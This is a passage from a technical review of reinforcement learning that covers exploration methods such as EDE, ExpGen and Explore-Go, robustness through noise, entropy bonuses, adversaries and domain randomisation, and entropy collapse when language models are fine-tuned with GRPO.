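They tested EDE on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels from the full range. EDE's median normalised test score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the algorithm it builds on. Its scores on individual games varied greatly:

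| Game | PPO, training levels | PPO, test | EDE, training levels | EDE, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 15.9 | 13.3 |
| Climber | 6.9 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 5.7 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Miner | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

In BigFish and Dodgeball, EDE scored far higher than PPO on both training and test levels. In Climber, it scored higher on training levels but no higher on test levels, so the gap between training and test scores grew. In Heist, it overfitted more than PPO, and in Miner it hardly learned to play. PPO and EDE differ in much more than exploration, so comparing EDE with QR-DQN better isolates the effect of exploration. Even in that comparison, some of the gain may also come from learning the training levels faster, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge.

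The kind of exploration mattered. Ordinary DQN doesn't separate disagreement from variability, and adding an ensemble bonus to it gave worse test results than DQN alone. EDE takes about two and a half times as long per training step as QR-DQN.

### Exploring at test time

Zisselman and colleagues instead let the agent explore in the new level. To motivate this, they trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes from a version of Procgen's Maze game in which the agent can't see the walls or the goal. It reached the goal in 85% of the training mazes but did about as well as a random policy in new ones. They expected such an agent to bump into walls until it could tell which training maze it was in, and then follow the solution it had memorised.

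An agent trained only to explore overfit much less. Zisselman and colleagues rewarded it for reaching states unlike those it had already visited in the same episode, and ignored the game's rewards. After training on 200 levels, the gap between training and test performance was 1.7% in Maze, compared with 38.8% for agents trained on the game's reward. In Jumper, the gaps were 8.5% and 27.5%. One explanation they offer is that the exploring policy contains no information about where the rewards were in the training levels, so it has less to memorise.

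Their method, ExpGen, combines this explorer with ten separately trained reward-seeking policies:

1. In each state, the agent checks whether enough of the ten policies choose the same action.
2. If they do, it takes that action.
3. If they don't, it follows the explorer for a random number of steps, which may bring it to a state where the policies agree.

With PPO as the underlying algorithm, ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% for LEEP and 56% for PPO alone. In Heist, where the player has to collect keys to open locks, it succeeded in 74% of new levels, compared with 24% for PPO. But in BigFish it scored only 6.0, against 18.5 for IDAAC, a method that trains policies to ignore irrelevant visual differences. Using IDAAC for the reward-seeking policies raised ExpGen's BigFish score to match IDAAC's.

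Exploring at test time is only suitable when mistakes do little harm. An agent lost in a maze can recover from some wrong turns, but a humanoid robot losing its balance may not recover from a wrong movement. Zisselman and colleagues also warn that a wrong action can be disastrous in some settings, and suggest checking that the policies agree on which actions are safe.

### The maze with coloured backgrounds

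During training, an agent can only explore states that are reachable from its training environments. If it learned the best action in every reachable state, it would pass any test that starts in one, even if it had only memorised a table of answers. That doesn't guarantee success in unreachable states, such as those in a maze with new walls. Yet EDE improved scores on new Procgen levels, and Weltevrede and colleagues tried to explain why exploration would help in unreachable states.

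One example is a cross-shaped maze with a goal in the centre and four arms, each two squares long. The agent can also jump between the ends of neighbouring arms. Each of the four training versions has its own background colour and starting arm. With a blue background, for instance, the agent starts at the top and has to move down twice. The test uses the same four starting positions with a white background, which no action in training can produce.

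Once the agent has found the shortest routes and stopped exploring, it sees two squares in each version, or eight of the 32 states outside the goal. In these eight states, the colour perfectly predicts the best action. The best action is down when the colour is blue, and each of the other colours goes with one of the remaining directions. If the agent also visits the other arms, it sees all eight squares against every colour. Blue then goes with each of the four directions equally often, so the colour doesn't help predict the best action.

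As with policy confounding, the correlation depends on which states the agent visits. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already studied the more general problem of agents that rely on irrelevant features in their observations. It changed the observations while keeping the underlying dynamics fixed. In the cross, exploration can remove the misleading pattern without any new colours.

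Weltevrede and colleagues compare this to *data augmentation*, which means training on altered copies of the data, such as cropped or recoloured images, so that a network learns to ignore the alterations. A square in the top arm with a green background is effectively a recoloured copy of the same square with a blue background. The agent gets this copy by walking there, without needing to be told that colour is irrelevant. An earlier version of the work, *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024), suggests that performance in new environments benefits especially from training on more states that share the same best action.

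In 100 runs, ordinary PPO learned all four training versions but did not consistently perform well on the white background. PPO with a dedicated exploration phase learned more slowly, but it reached similar training performance and did significantly better on the white background.

### When exploratory data teach the wrong values

Adding exploratory data had a drawback in a larger test by Weltevrede and colleagues, who used the Four Rooms grid with 200 training contexts and 200 test contexts. All the test contexts were unreachable because their doorway arrangements did not occur in training. The grid is small enough to calculate the best possible value of every state, so the researchers could measure the average error in the agent's value estimates across all reachable states.

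In the first experiment, adding a small share of random transitions to DQN's replay buffer barely changed training performance and slightly improved test performance, but increased the average value error.

The error comes from how Q-learning builds its targets. In the small grid from the start of this report, suppose the agent usually takes the middle row, but a random detour takes it from T2 to T3 and the episode data stop there. The target for moving right at T2 is 0.9 times the highest Q-value at T3. The correct value at T3 is 0.81, which gives a target of 0.73. If the agent has never tried any action at T3 and its network's highest estimate there happens to be 0.4, the target is 0.36. The network then learns the wrong value for T2, and the error spreads to T1 when the agent updates T1 from T2. As long as the agent prefers the middle row, it rarely returns to correct the error.

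Wrong targets can also create new spurious correlations. Suppose that in the cross, the target for a square in the right arm is correct on a green background and wrong on a blue one. To fit both targets, the network's output for that square has to depend on the background colour, which is the dependence that exploration was supposed to remove. Faulty data can still help on balance, because they weaken the original link between colour and action. In Four Rooms, the benefit of the random transitions slightly outweighed the harm.

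### Explore-Go

Weltevrede and colleagues designed *Explore-Go* to broaden the data without making the values less accurate. Each training episode works as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a number k at random between 0 and a maximum K. In Four Rooms, K was 50 and an episode could last 100 steps.
2. For k steps, an exploration policy controls the agent. It ignores the task's reward and seeks out actions and states that the agent has rarely tried.
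3. The main policy then takes over, treats the current state as the start of the episode and tries to reach the goal.
4. The main policy trains only on what happens after it takes over.

If the exploration phase leaves the agent at T3, the main policy has to get from there to the goal. The agent then repeatedly sees the results of that policy's choices at T3, T4 and T5, so its estimates there can become accurate. The agent reaches its new starting state by acting, so the simulator doesn't have to restore one, as it does in Self-Trajectory Augmentation. The method also suits on-policy algorithms such as PPO, because the current policy generates all the training data and only the starting states differ.

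Explore-Go improved test performance in Four Rooms with both DQN and PPO, averaged over 20 runs each. The comparison included exploration-phase steps, so Explore-Go agents trained on less data than ordinary agents. With PPO, Explore-Go also did worse on the training contexts. The exact value of K made little difference, although results declined when it was too small or too large.

Weltevrede and colleagues then compared Explore-Go with two ways of exploring throughout each episode. The first used many copies of the agent with different exploration bonuses, an idea taken from EDE. These agents tried a larger fraction of all possible state-action pairs than Explore-Go agents, but generalised worse and had much larger value errors. The second raised the exploration bonus of ordinary DQN from 0.01 to 0.5. This broadened coverage and made the replay buffer more diverse, but it did not make the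 values more accurate, and the agents again generalised worse than Explore-Go agents. The comparison is not evidence against EDE as a whole, because it left out the ensemble that directs EDE's exploration.

In another experiment, Weltevrede and colleagues kept Explore-Go's exploration phase but added its data to the replay buffer. The value error rose and test performance fell. This supports their explanation, because the agents still practised from varied starting states and differed only in what they trained on. But the extra data also took up part of each training batch, so the main policy learned less from its own attempts to reach the goal. They acknowledge that their results don't fully isolate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy.

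### Too little exploration, or too many errors

"Exploration-induced overfitting" can therefore refer to two opposite problems. An agent may overfit because it stopped exploring, as in the coloured maze, where its last eight states all support a misleading rule. It may also overfit to errors that exploration introduced, when its data include many states whose values it never learned properly. Either could cause a large gap between training and test scores.

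More exploration helps an agent that has seen too few states, but it may give an agent with inaccurate value estimates more wrong targets to fit. The second agent needs to act from the states it has already found until its estimates there are accurate. In a small simulator, a designer can tell which problem an agent has by measuring coverage and value error separately, as Weltevrede and colleagues did in Four Rooms. In most real tasks, nobody knows the correct values, so the designer can't measure value error this way.

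The evidence for Explore-Go comes mostly from small environments in which the agent has to reach a particular place or position. The largest test was a first-person maze in the video game engine ViZDoom, with four possible goal locations in training and 14 in the test. Explore-Go also improved test performance there. A version of SAC that learned from images generalised significantly better with Explore-Go in one of two simulated control tasks. When the agents received exact positions and speeds instead of images, the advantage was slight and may have been due to chance. One possible reason for the difference is that images contain more irrelevant detail that an agent can overfit to.

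Weltevrede and colleagues chose tasks that are hard to generalise from but not especially hard to explore. In a task where most random behaviour ends in a fall, an exploration phase could leave the main policy in states from which no policy can succeed. Their main results also concern new layouts, so they don't measure how well an agent recovers from a push in a layout it knows.

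## Training with noise, entropy bonuses and adversaries

Exploration usually fades during training, but a designer can add disturbances that persist, such as a slippery floor or random pushes. The agent then continues to collect data from states off its usual route, and the disturbances may give it a reason to keep a safety margin, as slips do for the cliff walker. How well this works depends on which disturbances the designer includes and whether the agent trains for average or worst-case conditions.

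Suppose that one route earns 10 in calm weather and nothing in wind, while another earns 7 in calm weather and 6 in wind. If the wind blows in a fifth of training episodes, the first route averages 8 and the second 6.8, so an agent that maximises its average reward takes the first. It switches only if the wind blows in more than a third of episodes. A *robust*, or *max-min*, objective judges each policy by its worst result, so it favours the second route however rare the wind is:

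$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\tilde p\in\mathcal P,\;\tilde r\in\mathcal R}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p,\pi}\Big[\sum_t \tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here p̃ and r̃ are altered versions of the environment's dynamics and reward. The designer chooses the sets P and R, and the objective gives no protection against changes outside them.

### Sticky actions and memorised games

An Atari game normally responds to the same actions in the same way every time, so a program can score well by memorising a sequence of moves. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) demonstrated this with a program called the Brute. It stores a tree of all the sequences it has tried and replays the best one, with an occasional random move to look for improvements. On Asterix and Space Invaders, it scored about twice as much as DQN.

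They then made the actions *sticky*, so that at each step the game had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Under this rule, a plan of 20 moves, each different from the one before, runs exactly as intended only 0.3% of the time.

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
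| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Both programs learned from scratch in the games with sticky actions. DQN's steady scores therefore show that it can learn despite the noise, but they don't show that an agent trained without noise would cope with it later.

Other kinds of randomness have different weaknesses. Random starting positions leave the rest of the game deterministic, so programs like the Brute still do well. Replacing some actions with random ones can be too harsh in games like Q\*bert, where a single wrong move can send the player off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, a careful player can stop moving before reaching the edge, because the last move is unlikely to repeat for long.

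Training with noise can also lower scores in undisturbed games. Machado and colleagues reproduce results by Hausknecht and Stone on 61 Atari games. In those results, agents trained with some randomness did worse in the deterministic games than agents that had memorised their moves, but coped better with random disturbances.

Sticky actions usually move an agent only a step or two off its route. The agent still rarely reaches states that require a long run of slips, as in Key2Door.

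### A guarantee for entropy bonuses

With an entropy bonus, the noise comes from the policy itself. *Maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, of which SAC is the best-known example, maximises

$$J(\pi;p,r)=\mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\Big]$$

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that an agent that does this also maximises a lower bound on a max-min objective. Their proof sets α to 1 and assumes that all rewards are positive. To protect a reward r, the agent has to train on a more pessimistic one:

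$$\bar r=\frac{1}{T}\ln r(s,a)+H(s'\mid s,a)$$

The logarithm makes very low rewards count heavily, and the second term favours places where the outcome of an action is naturally uncertain. The theorem covers any altered dynamics p̃ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\sum_{a,s'}\frac{p(s'\mid s_t,a)}{\tilde p(s'\mid s_t,a)}\Big]\le b$$

(With continuous states and actions, an integral replaces the inner sum.) The fraction is large where the change makes a normally likely outcome unlikely, so b acts as a budget for an adversary who alters the dynamics. For every p̃ within this budget,

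$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\;\ge\; T\,e^{\,J(\pi;p,\bar r)-b}$$

The inequality in Eysenbach and Levine leaves out b, but a one-step task shows that b is necessary. Suppose there are two equally likely actions, one possible next state and a reward that is always 1. The agent can't earn more than 1 (or 1.69 with the entropy bonus), yet without b the lower bound would be 2. Since b is fixed in advance, including it doesn't change which policy has the highest bound.

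The proof has three main steps:

1. Write the return under p̃ as an average over ordinary trajectories, each weighted by how much likelier or less likely p̃ makes it.
2. Take the logarithm. By Jensen's inequality, the log of an average is at least the average of the logs, so each weight becomes a sum of terms ln p̃ − ln p. The altered dynamics now look like a deduction from the reward.
3. Limit the deduction. For any function f, the log of the sum of e^f is at least the average of f plus the entropy of the distribution used for the average. With f = ln p − ln p̃, the total deduction is at most b minus the combined entropy of the actions and next states.

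A given budget therefore does less damage to a more random policy, because the adversary has to spread it over the outcomes of several actions instead of concentrating it on one.

In the small grid, making every move fail a tenth of the time uses about 0.1 of the budget per step, on top of what unchanged dynamics use. A new wall that makes a move on the agent's route impossible would use an infinite amount. The theorem therefore covers moves that sometimes fail, but not new walls that block the route. The limit applies to an average over the agent's own trajectories, so the adversary can use most of the budget on a few important states.

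Most engineers train on the ordinary reward, so the guarantee applies to a different reward from the one they chose. The pessimistic reward is hard to calculate unless the dynamics are equally random everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine leave open whether their set of disturbances includes the ones that control engineers usually guard against.

In one of their experiments, a robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole. After training, they moved the hole in the most harmful direction they could find. With small shifts, agents trained with or without the entropy bonus succeeded nearly 100% of the time. With shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded, and with larger shifts neither did. The ordinary agent always took the same route to the hole, while the maximum-entropy agent used many.

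In another experiment, which is closer to a gust of wind, the arm had to push a puck to a target, and the researchers moved the puck after 20 steps. Every agent did well without the disturbance, but only the one with the largest entropy weight coped with large displacements. A small bonus may therefore give little protection. The protection may also depend on the agent still acting at random after training, since an agent that always takes its most likely action could go back to following a single route.

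### When success needs precise actions

The same preference for varied actions can lead an agent to the wrong policy. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, trace this to the *soft value* of a state, which counts future entropy as well as reward:

$$V(s)=\alpha\ln\int e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}\,da$$

A state has a high soft value if its best actions earn high rewards or if a wide range of its actions earn tolerable ones. In the simplest example, each action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state and a positive one to a bad state. In the good state, a second action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of 1, and any other action earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1.

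The right choice is to go to the good state and act precisely. But with α = 1 and γ = 0.99, the soft value of choosing the good state is 0.99 × ln(0.2e), or −0.603, which is lower than the bad state's 0.99 × ln(2/e), or −0.304. SAC therefore learned to go to the bad state, while PPO, without an entropy bonus, learned to go to the good one. More training wouldn't help SAC, because its choice is optimal for its objective. With these rewards, the good state would be optimal under SAC's objective if α were below about 0.87, but for any α there are rewards that make the wrong choice optimal.

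Zhang, Chang and Gao prove a general version for tasks with continuous actions. They insert an extra state before each possible next state, where one range of actions continues the task and another ends it. They can adjust the widths of these ranges and the reward for ending to make any behaviour optimal for a maximum-entropy agent in the preceding state, without changing the ordinary optimal policy. If they do this throughout a task, the maximum-entropy agent's best policy can earn as little as the worst policy in the original task.

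In a comparison of SAC and PPO on six control tasks, with five runs each, SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast car along a path, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting round a wall and hopping. SAC could fly the quadrotor when the simulation was simplified, but always failed with more realistic dynamics and separate control of all four rotors.

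The car example shows how entropy can interfere with recovery. In one state, where the car was about to leave its path, SAC steered it further away, while PPO braked and steered back. A second value estimate, trained on SAC's own data without the entropy term, correctly rated steering back as the better action. SAC's data therefore contained the necessary information, but the entropy available further off the path led SAC to overvalue those states.

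To check this explanation, Zhang, Chang and Gao modified SAC to use the ordinary values wherever the two estimates differed greatly. The change improved SAC's control of the car and the quadrotor. Automatically adjusting a single entropy weight for the whole task helped in some cases, but SAC still did not outperform PPO on the three tasks where it had been behind.

These results don't contradict the robustness theorem, because the minimum it guarantees can be low. An entropy bonus is most useful where many actions lead to success, as when pushing a puck across an open table. Where only a narrow range of actions works, the bonus can make a policy worse even without disturbance.

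### Adversaries that apply forces

Another approach is to train an adversary to find harmful disturbances. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), the main agent controls a simulated robot while an adversary pushes on chosen parts of its body, such as a hopper's foot. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. The agent trains against a fixed adversary, then the adversary trains against a fixed agent, and the cycle repeats.

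Because the adversary keeps adapting, it can find new weak points as the agent's policy settles, whereas fixed random noise may rarely hit one. Training against an adversary also did little harm to performance without disturbances. In that setting, the best agent trained this way scored 7% more than the best ordinary agent on a running cheetah and 8% more on a two-legged walker, and about 1% less on the hopper and a swimmer. The adversarially trained agents also coped better when Pinto and colleagues changed the robots' masses or the friction of the floor, although the adversary had only applied forces during training.

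The designer has to limit the adversary's strength, since a strong enough one can stop the agent from ever succeeding. The agent then learns mostly from hopeless situations. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, describe this instability as a continuing problem and propose having the two sides compete over a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{total cost to the agent}}{\text{total squared size of the disturbances}}$$

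Doubling every force quadruples the denominator, so this helps the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples. On a double pendulum, the method had the lowest cost at every force tested, including one beyond the training range, and in eight of nine combinations of altered masses. Its advantage was smaller on a single pendulum, and the experiments did not include walking robots.

An agent may also learn to beat only the adversary it trains against, as KataGo did when it trained against cyclic attacks. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) therefore uses a group of adversaries. Training against one adversary was enough to make agents relatively resistant to random action noise, but training against the group worked better against newly learned attacks. Updating every adversary gave poor results, so the method updates only the most harmful ones.

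### Adversaries that alter observations

An adversary can also falsify the robot's sensor readings without disturbing the robot itself. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalise this as a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, or SA-MDP. When the true state is s, the adversary shows the agent some ŝ from a set B(s) of nearby readings. The agent acts on ŝ, but the environment responds according to s.

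Simply training under such attacks worked badly. In tests without attacks, an ordinary PPO humanoid scored 5,271, while one trained with attacks on its observations in half of the steps scored only 234.

They had more success with a penalty on how much the policy's action changes within B(s). For a robot with one motor, a mean command μ and exploration noise of standard deviation σ, the penalty is

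$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s}\;\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\left(\frac{\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

The sum covers the states the agent visits during training. With this penalty, the humanoid scored 6,624 without attacks and 6,074 under the strongest of five attacks, where a humanoid trained without the penalty scored 884. When not under attack, the hopper and walker performed about as well with the penalty as without it, or slightly better.

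Zhang, Chen and colleagues justify the penalty with a proof that the loss in value is at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities. But with γ = 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest possible reward, so the bound is informative only if the probabilities change by less than about 1%. The improvement in the humanoid is therefore better evidence for the method than the bound is. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) builds on the same framework by alternating between training the agent and training an adversary that alters its observations.

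The penalty makes the policy smoother around states the agent already visits but doesn't lead it to new ones, so it doesn't directly help after a push that substantially changes the robot's posture. This may be why PPO humanoids trained against disturbed observations still fell so often in relay tests.

### Robust to attacks but not to brightness

A policy that resists one kind of altered observation may not resist another. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tested Atari agents trained with the SA-MDP method and a similar method, RADIAL. The tests made simple changes to the whole screen, such as brightening, slightly rotating or blurring it.

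When Korkmaz raised image brightness by 3.1 to 20 units, an adversarially trained agent's performance collapsed almost completely, while an ordinary agent's barely changed. One explanation is that adversarial attacks mostly add fine detail to an image, so an agent trained against them can learn to resist fine detail while becoming more sensitive to broad changes such as brightness.

In a second set of results, stronger alterations made nearly all the agents fail, however they had been trained. But in the game BankHeist, blurring the screen reduced the SA-MDP agent's performance by only 0.3%, compared with 98% for the ordinary agent. Adversarial training therefore made agents more fragile to some changes and less fragile to others.

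The guarantee behind the SA-MDP method also covers only much smaller changes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained their Atari agents to withstand a change of one brightness level per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. The collapse shows that an agent can lose robustness it would have had without the special training, but it doesn't disprove the guarantee, because a shift of 3.1 or more lies outside that range. In an earlier study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2022) found that adversarially trained agents were still sensitive to some of the same directions of change as ordinary ones.

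### Randomised physics and random pushes

*Domain randomisation* varies the simulator's properties, such as masses and friction, during training. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) used it to train a robot arm to push an object to a target. The policy was trained only in simulation, but it performed about as well on a real arm.

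In its simplest form, the designer draws each property from a fixed range, and the agent maximises its average reward over the draws. A rare combination of properties therefore has little influence on the policy, like the wind in the two-route example. The results also depend on the ranges, as Lee and Lee point out. Varying the physics doesn't necessarily take the agent to new states, as the CartPole experiments with 61 pole lengths showed.

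Random pushes do so more directly. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes early work in which varying the starting states, outside forces, goals and motor noise made simulated walking controllers more robust. Current humanoid training uses much larger disturbances. In *ReLoco* (2026), every 15 to 20 seconds each simulated robot suddenly turns and gains or loses up to 5 metres per second of forward speed and 3 of sideways speed, which can knock it over.

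*ReLoco* also starts half of its simulated robots at some stage of getting up, from lying on the ground to nearly upright, and the other half from a full range of walking and recovery movements. Early in training, an upward force on the head helps fallen robots stand. The pushes give the robots practice at losing balance, and the varied starts let them practice getting up regardless of how often they fall.

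In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), a simulated humanoid returned to standing in 93.4% of 10,000 trials from varied positions. It absorbed small pushes with its ankles, adjusted its hips or stepped for larger ones, and braced itself with its hands at 300 newtons or more. Most failures occurred when its limbs got stuck against the ground and it couldn't stand up in time.

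The other rewards in training affect how well a robot recovers. In *Predictive Style Matching* (2026), humanoids trained to follow recorded human movements lost more of their resistance to pushes than those given more freedom, especially for pushes from the side, where recovery required poses least like the recorded ones. *ADP* (2026) reports an average recovery time 47.9% shorter than with AMP, a method that rewards natural-looking movement. The average includes a fixed time penalty for each fall, so it reflects both quicker recovery and fewer falls.

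A robot that withstands one push may not withstand others. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) tested a two-legged robot with more than 300 pushes and found that it withstood pushes to its back and sides better than pushes from the front. *Reflex-Informed Neuromuscular Reinforcement Learning for Muscle-Driven Locomotion* (2026) tested a simulated walker with a single push of 100 newtons, and it kept walking for the full 25 seconds. When the same push came every five seconds, the trial ended after 20.1 seconds, which suggests that surviving one push can still leave a walker less able to survive the next.

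### Choosing which disturbances to train on

For an agent that fails off its usual path, the most important difference between these methods is whether they add new states to its training data. Forces and pushes add them directly, and action noise adds nearby ones. The SA-MDP penalty adds none, so it is better suited to sensor errors than to recovery.

| Method | What it adds to training | Effect on ordinary performance | What it can leave out |
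|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky actions | States a few slips away | Small for DQN, ruinous for memorised sequences | States that need many slips, new layouts |
| Entropy bonus | Varied actions and routes | Can prevent success where actions must be precise | Changes that make normal outcomes impossible |
| Adversarial forces | States where the current policy is weak | Between a 1% loss and an 8% gain in Pinto and colleagues' tests, but training can become unstable | Attacks unlike those of the training adversary |
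| SA-MDP penalty | Similar actions for similar observations | Little loss, and a gain on the humanoid | Real changes of state, larger changes to the image |
| Domain randomisation | Different masses, friction and other properties | One policy has to suit many conditions | Values outside the chosen ranges, sudden pushes |
| Random pushes | Loss of balance and recovery | Can conflict with rewards for natural movement | Untested directions, strengths and timings |

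## Language models and robot policies fine-tuned by reinforcement learning

Most of the agents in the earlier experiments learned from scratch, so they knew only what their own experience had taught them. A large language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, in *pretraining*, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the resulting *base model*. Pretraining may already have taught the model what to do in situations that never come up during fine-tuning, so it could collect very narrow data and still not become brittle.

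The terms carry over fairly directly to language models. The model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is all the text so far, including the problem, the model's working and any results from tools such as a calculator or web search. The action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. Rewording the problem changes the starting state. Inserting a wrong step into a half-finished solution moves the model to a different state, as a gust does in the grid, and an unexpected tool result changes how the environment responds.

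A language model can't undo a wrong step, because the step stays in the text. To recover, it has to detect the mistake and write a correction. The state after a mistake is controllable if some model could still reach the right answer from it. Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so researchers can't count visits to each state as they do in CartPole. Instead, they usually measure how varied the model's output is.

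### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

Many language models learn mathematics and programming through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks each final answer. A common algorithm for this is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
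3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group to get the answer's advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

4. An update makes every token of the above-average answers more likely and every token of the below-average ones less likely, with a limit on the change like the one in PPO.

If two of the eight answers are right, each of these has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, as is always the case when they are identical, they get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A problem that the model solves half the time produces a mix of right and wrong answers in 99% of groups. At a success rate of 1% or 99%, only 8% of groups are mixed. The training signal therefore weakens as a model becomes more predictable, and *Curriculum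 Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new reasoning provide no signal.

This can also trap a model. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) describes a run with a variant of GRPO in which accuracy on a maths test fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. The model's answers had grown to the maximum length and no longer marked a final result in the format the checker required. Since nearly every answer failed, most updates contained no useful signal, and accuracy stayed near zero.

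### Entropy collapse

GRPO often makes a model's choices almost deterministic very early in training, an effect known as *entropy collapse*. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a maths model with seven billion parameters (adjustable weights). Its average entropy per token started at about 0.25, dropped sharply in the first 50 steps and soon came close to zero.

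Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that a simple curve relates a model's score R to its entropy H:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The constants a and b depend on the training run. When the entropy reaches zero, the score reaches its ceiling of b − a. The curve describes 11 models trained without any steps to keep entropy up. Cui and colleagues found that after 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gains. For a model whose entropy starts at 0.25 and ends at zero, the formula predicts that a 73% fall should bring 75% of the gain.

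To explain the fall, Cui and colleagues looked at how one update changes the entropy of the next-token probabilities. If each token has its own logit, then for a small step size η,

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\;\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ln\pi(a),\;\pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

Entropy falls when the covariance is positive, as it usually is when the likelier tokens are also the better ones. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the likely token leads to the right answer and the other doesn't, the covariance is 0.071 and entropy falls by 0.071η. If the unlikely token is the right one, entropy rises by the same amount. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, as expected of a model that is usually right when confident. This is the same self-reinforcement that makes likely actions likelier in any softmax policy.

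*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the dividing line for rewarding a single token. Entropy rises if the token's probability is below e^(−H) and falls if it is above. In the two-token example the line is at 0.61. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, sort the updates into four cases:

| | The token was likely | The token was unlikely |
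|---|---|---|
| It was part of a right answer | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| It was part of a wrong answer | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

In their experiments, training only on right answers made entropy collapse quickly, while training only on wrong answers kept it high. Xu and colleagues add up the estimated effects of all the tokens in a batch on entropy and call the sum the *entropy flow*. During the first 50 steps, the decreases were much larger than the increases. They correct this by rescaling the two groups until they balance. If the decreases add up to 3 and the increases to 1, the method halves the decreases and multiplies the increases by 1.5, so that both total 1.5.

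The limit on each update contributes to the collapse in entropy. GRPO normally stops encouraging a token once its probability is 20% above its earlier value. A token that starts at 80% can reach 96%, but one that starts at 1% can reach only 1.2%, so the limit mainly restricts rare tokens, and making those more likely would raise entropy. When Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) raised the limit to 28% in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, entropy increased instead of collapsing.

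Researchers disagree about how accurate the covariance account is. Hao and colleagues found that Cui and colleagues' estimates barely correlated with the actual changes in entropy, with coefficients of 0.05 or less, compared with about 0.4 for Hao and colleagues' own formula. Yu and colleagues found that the covariance correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between successive saved models in 95.5% of cases. The results are compatible because Yu and colleagues calculated the covariance over the model's whole vocabulary, while Hao and colleagues attribute the poor estimates to an assumption that entropy is the same across all the problems in a batch.

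Limiting the updates with the highest covariance seems to help. According to *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for the training framework verl, the better of Cui and colleagues' two methods raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on seven maths tests from 45.8 to 52.2. A smaller model gained only two points.

### Does training reduce the range of problems a model can solve?

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k answers to a problem is right. If each answer succeeds with probability p, it equals

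$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 16%, and with 256 attempts it almost always solves both. If training changes the success rates to 90% and 0.01%, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@256 drops to 51% because the model now rarely solves the second problem even in 256 attempts.

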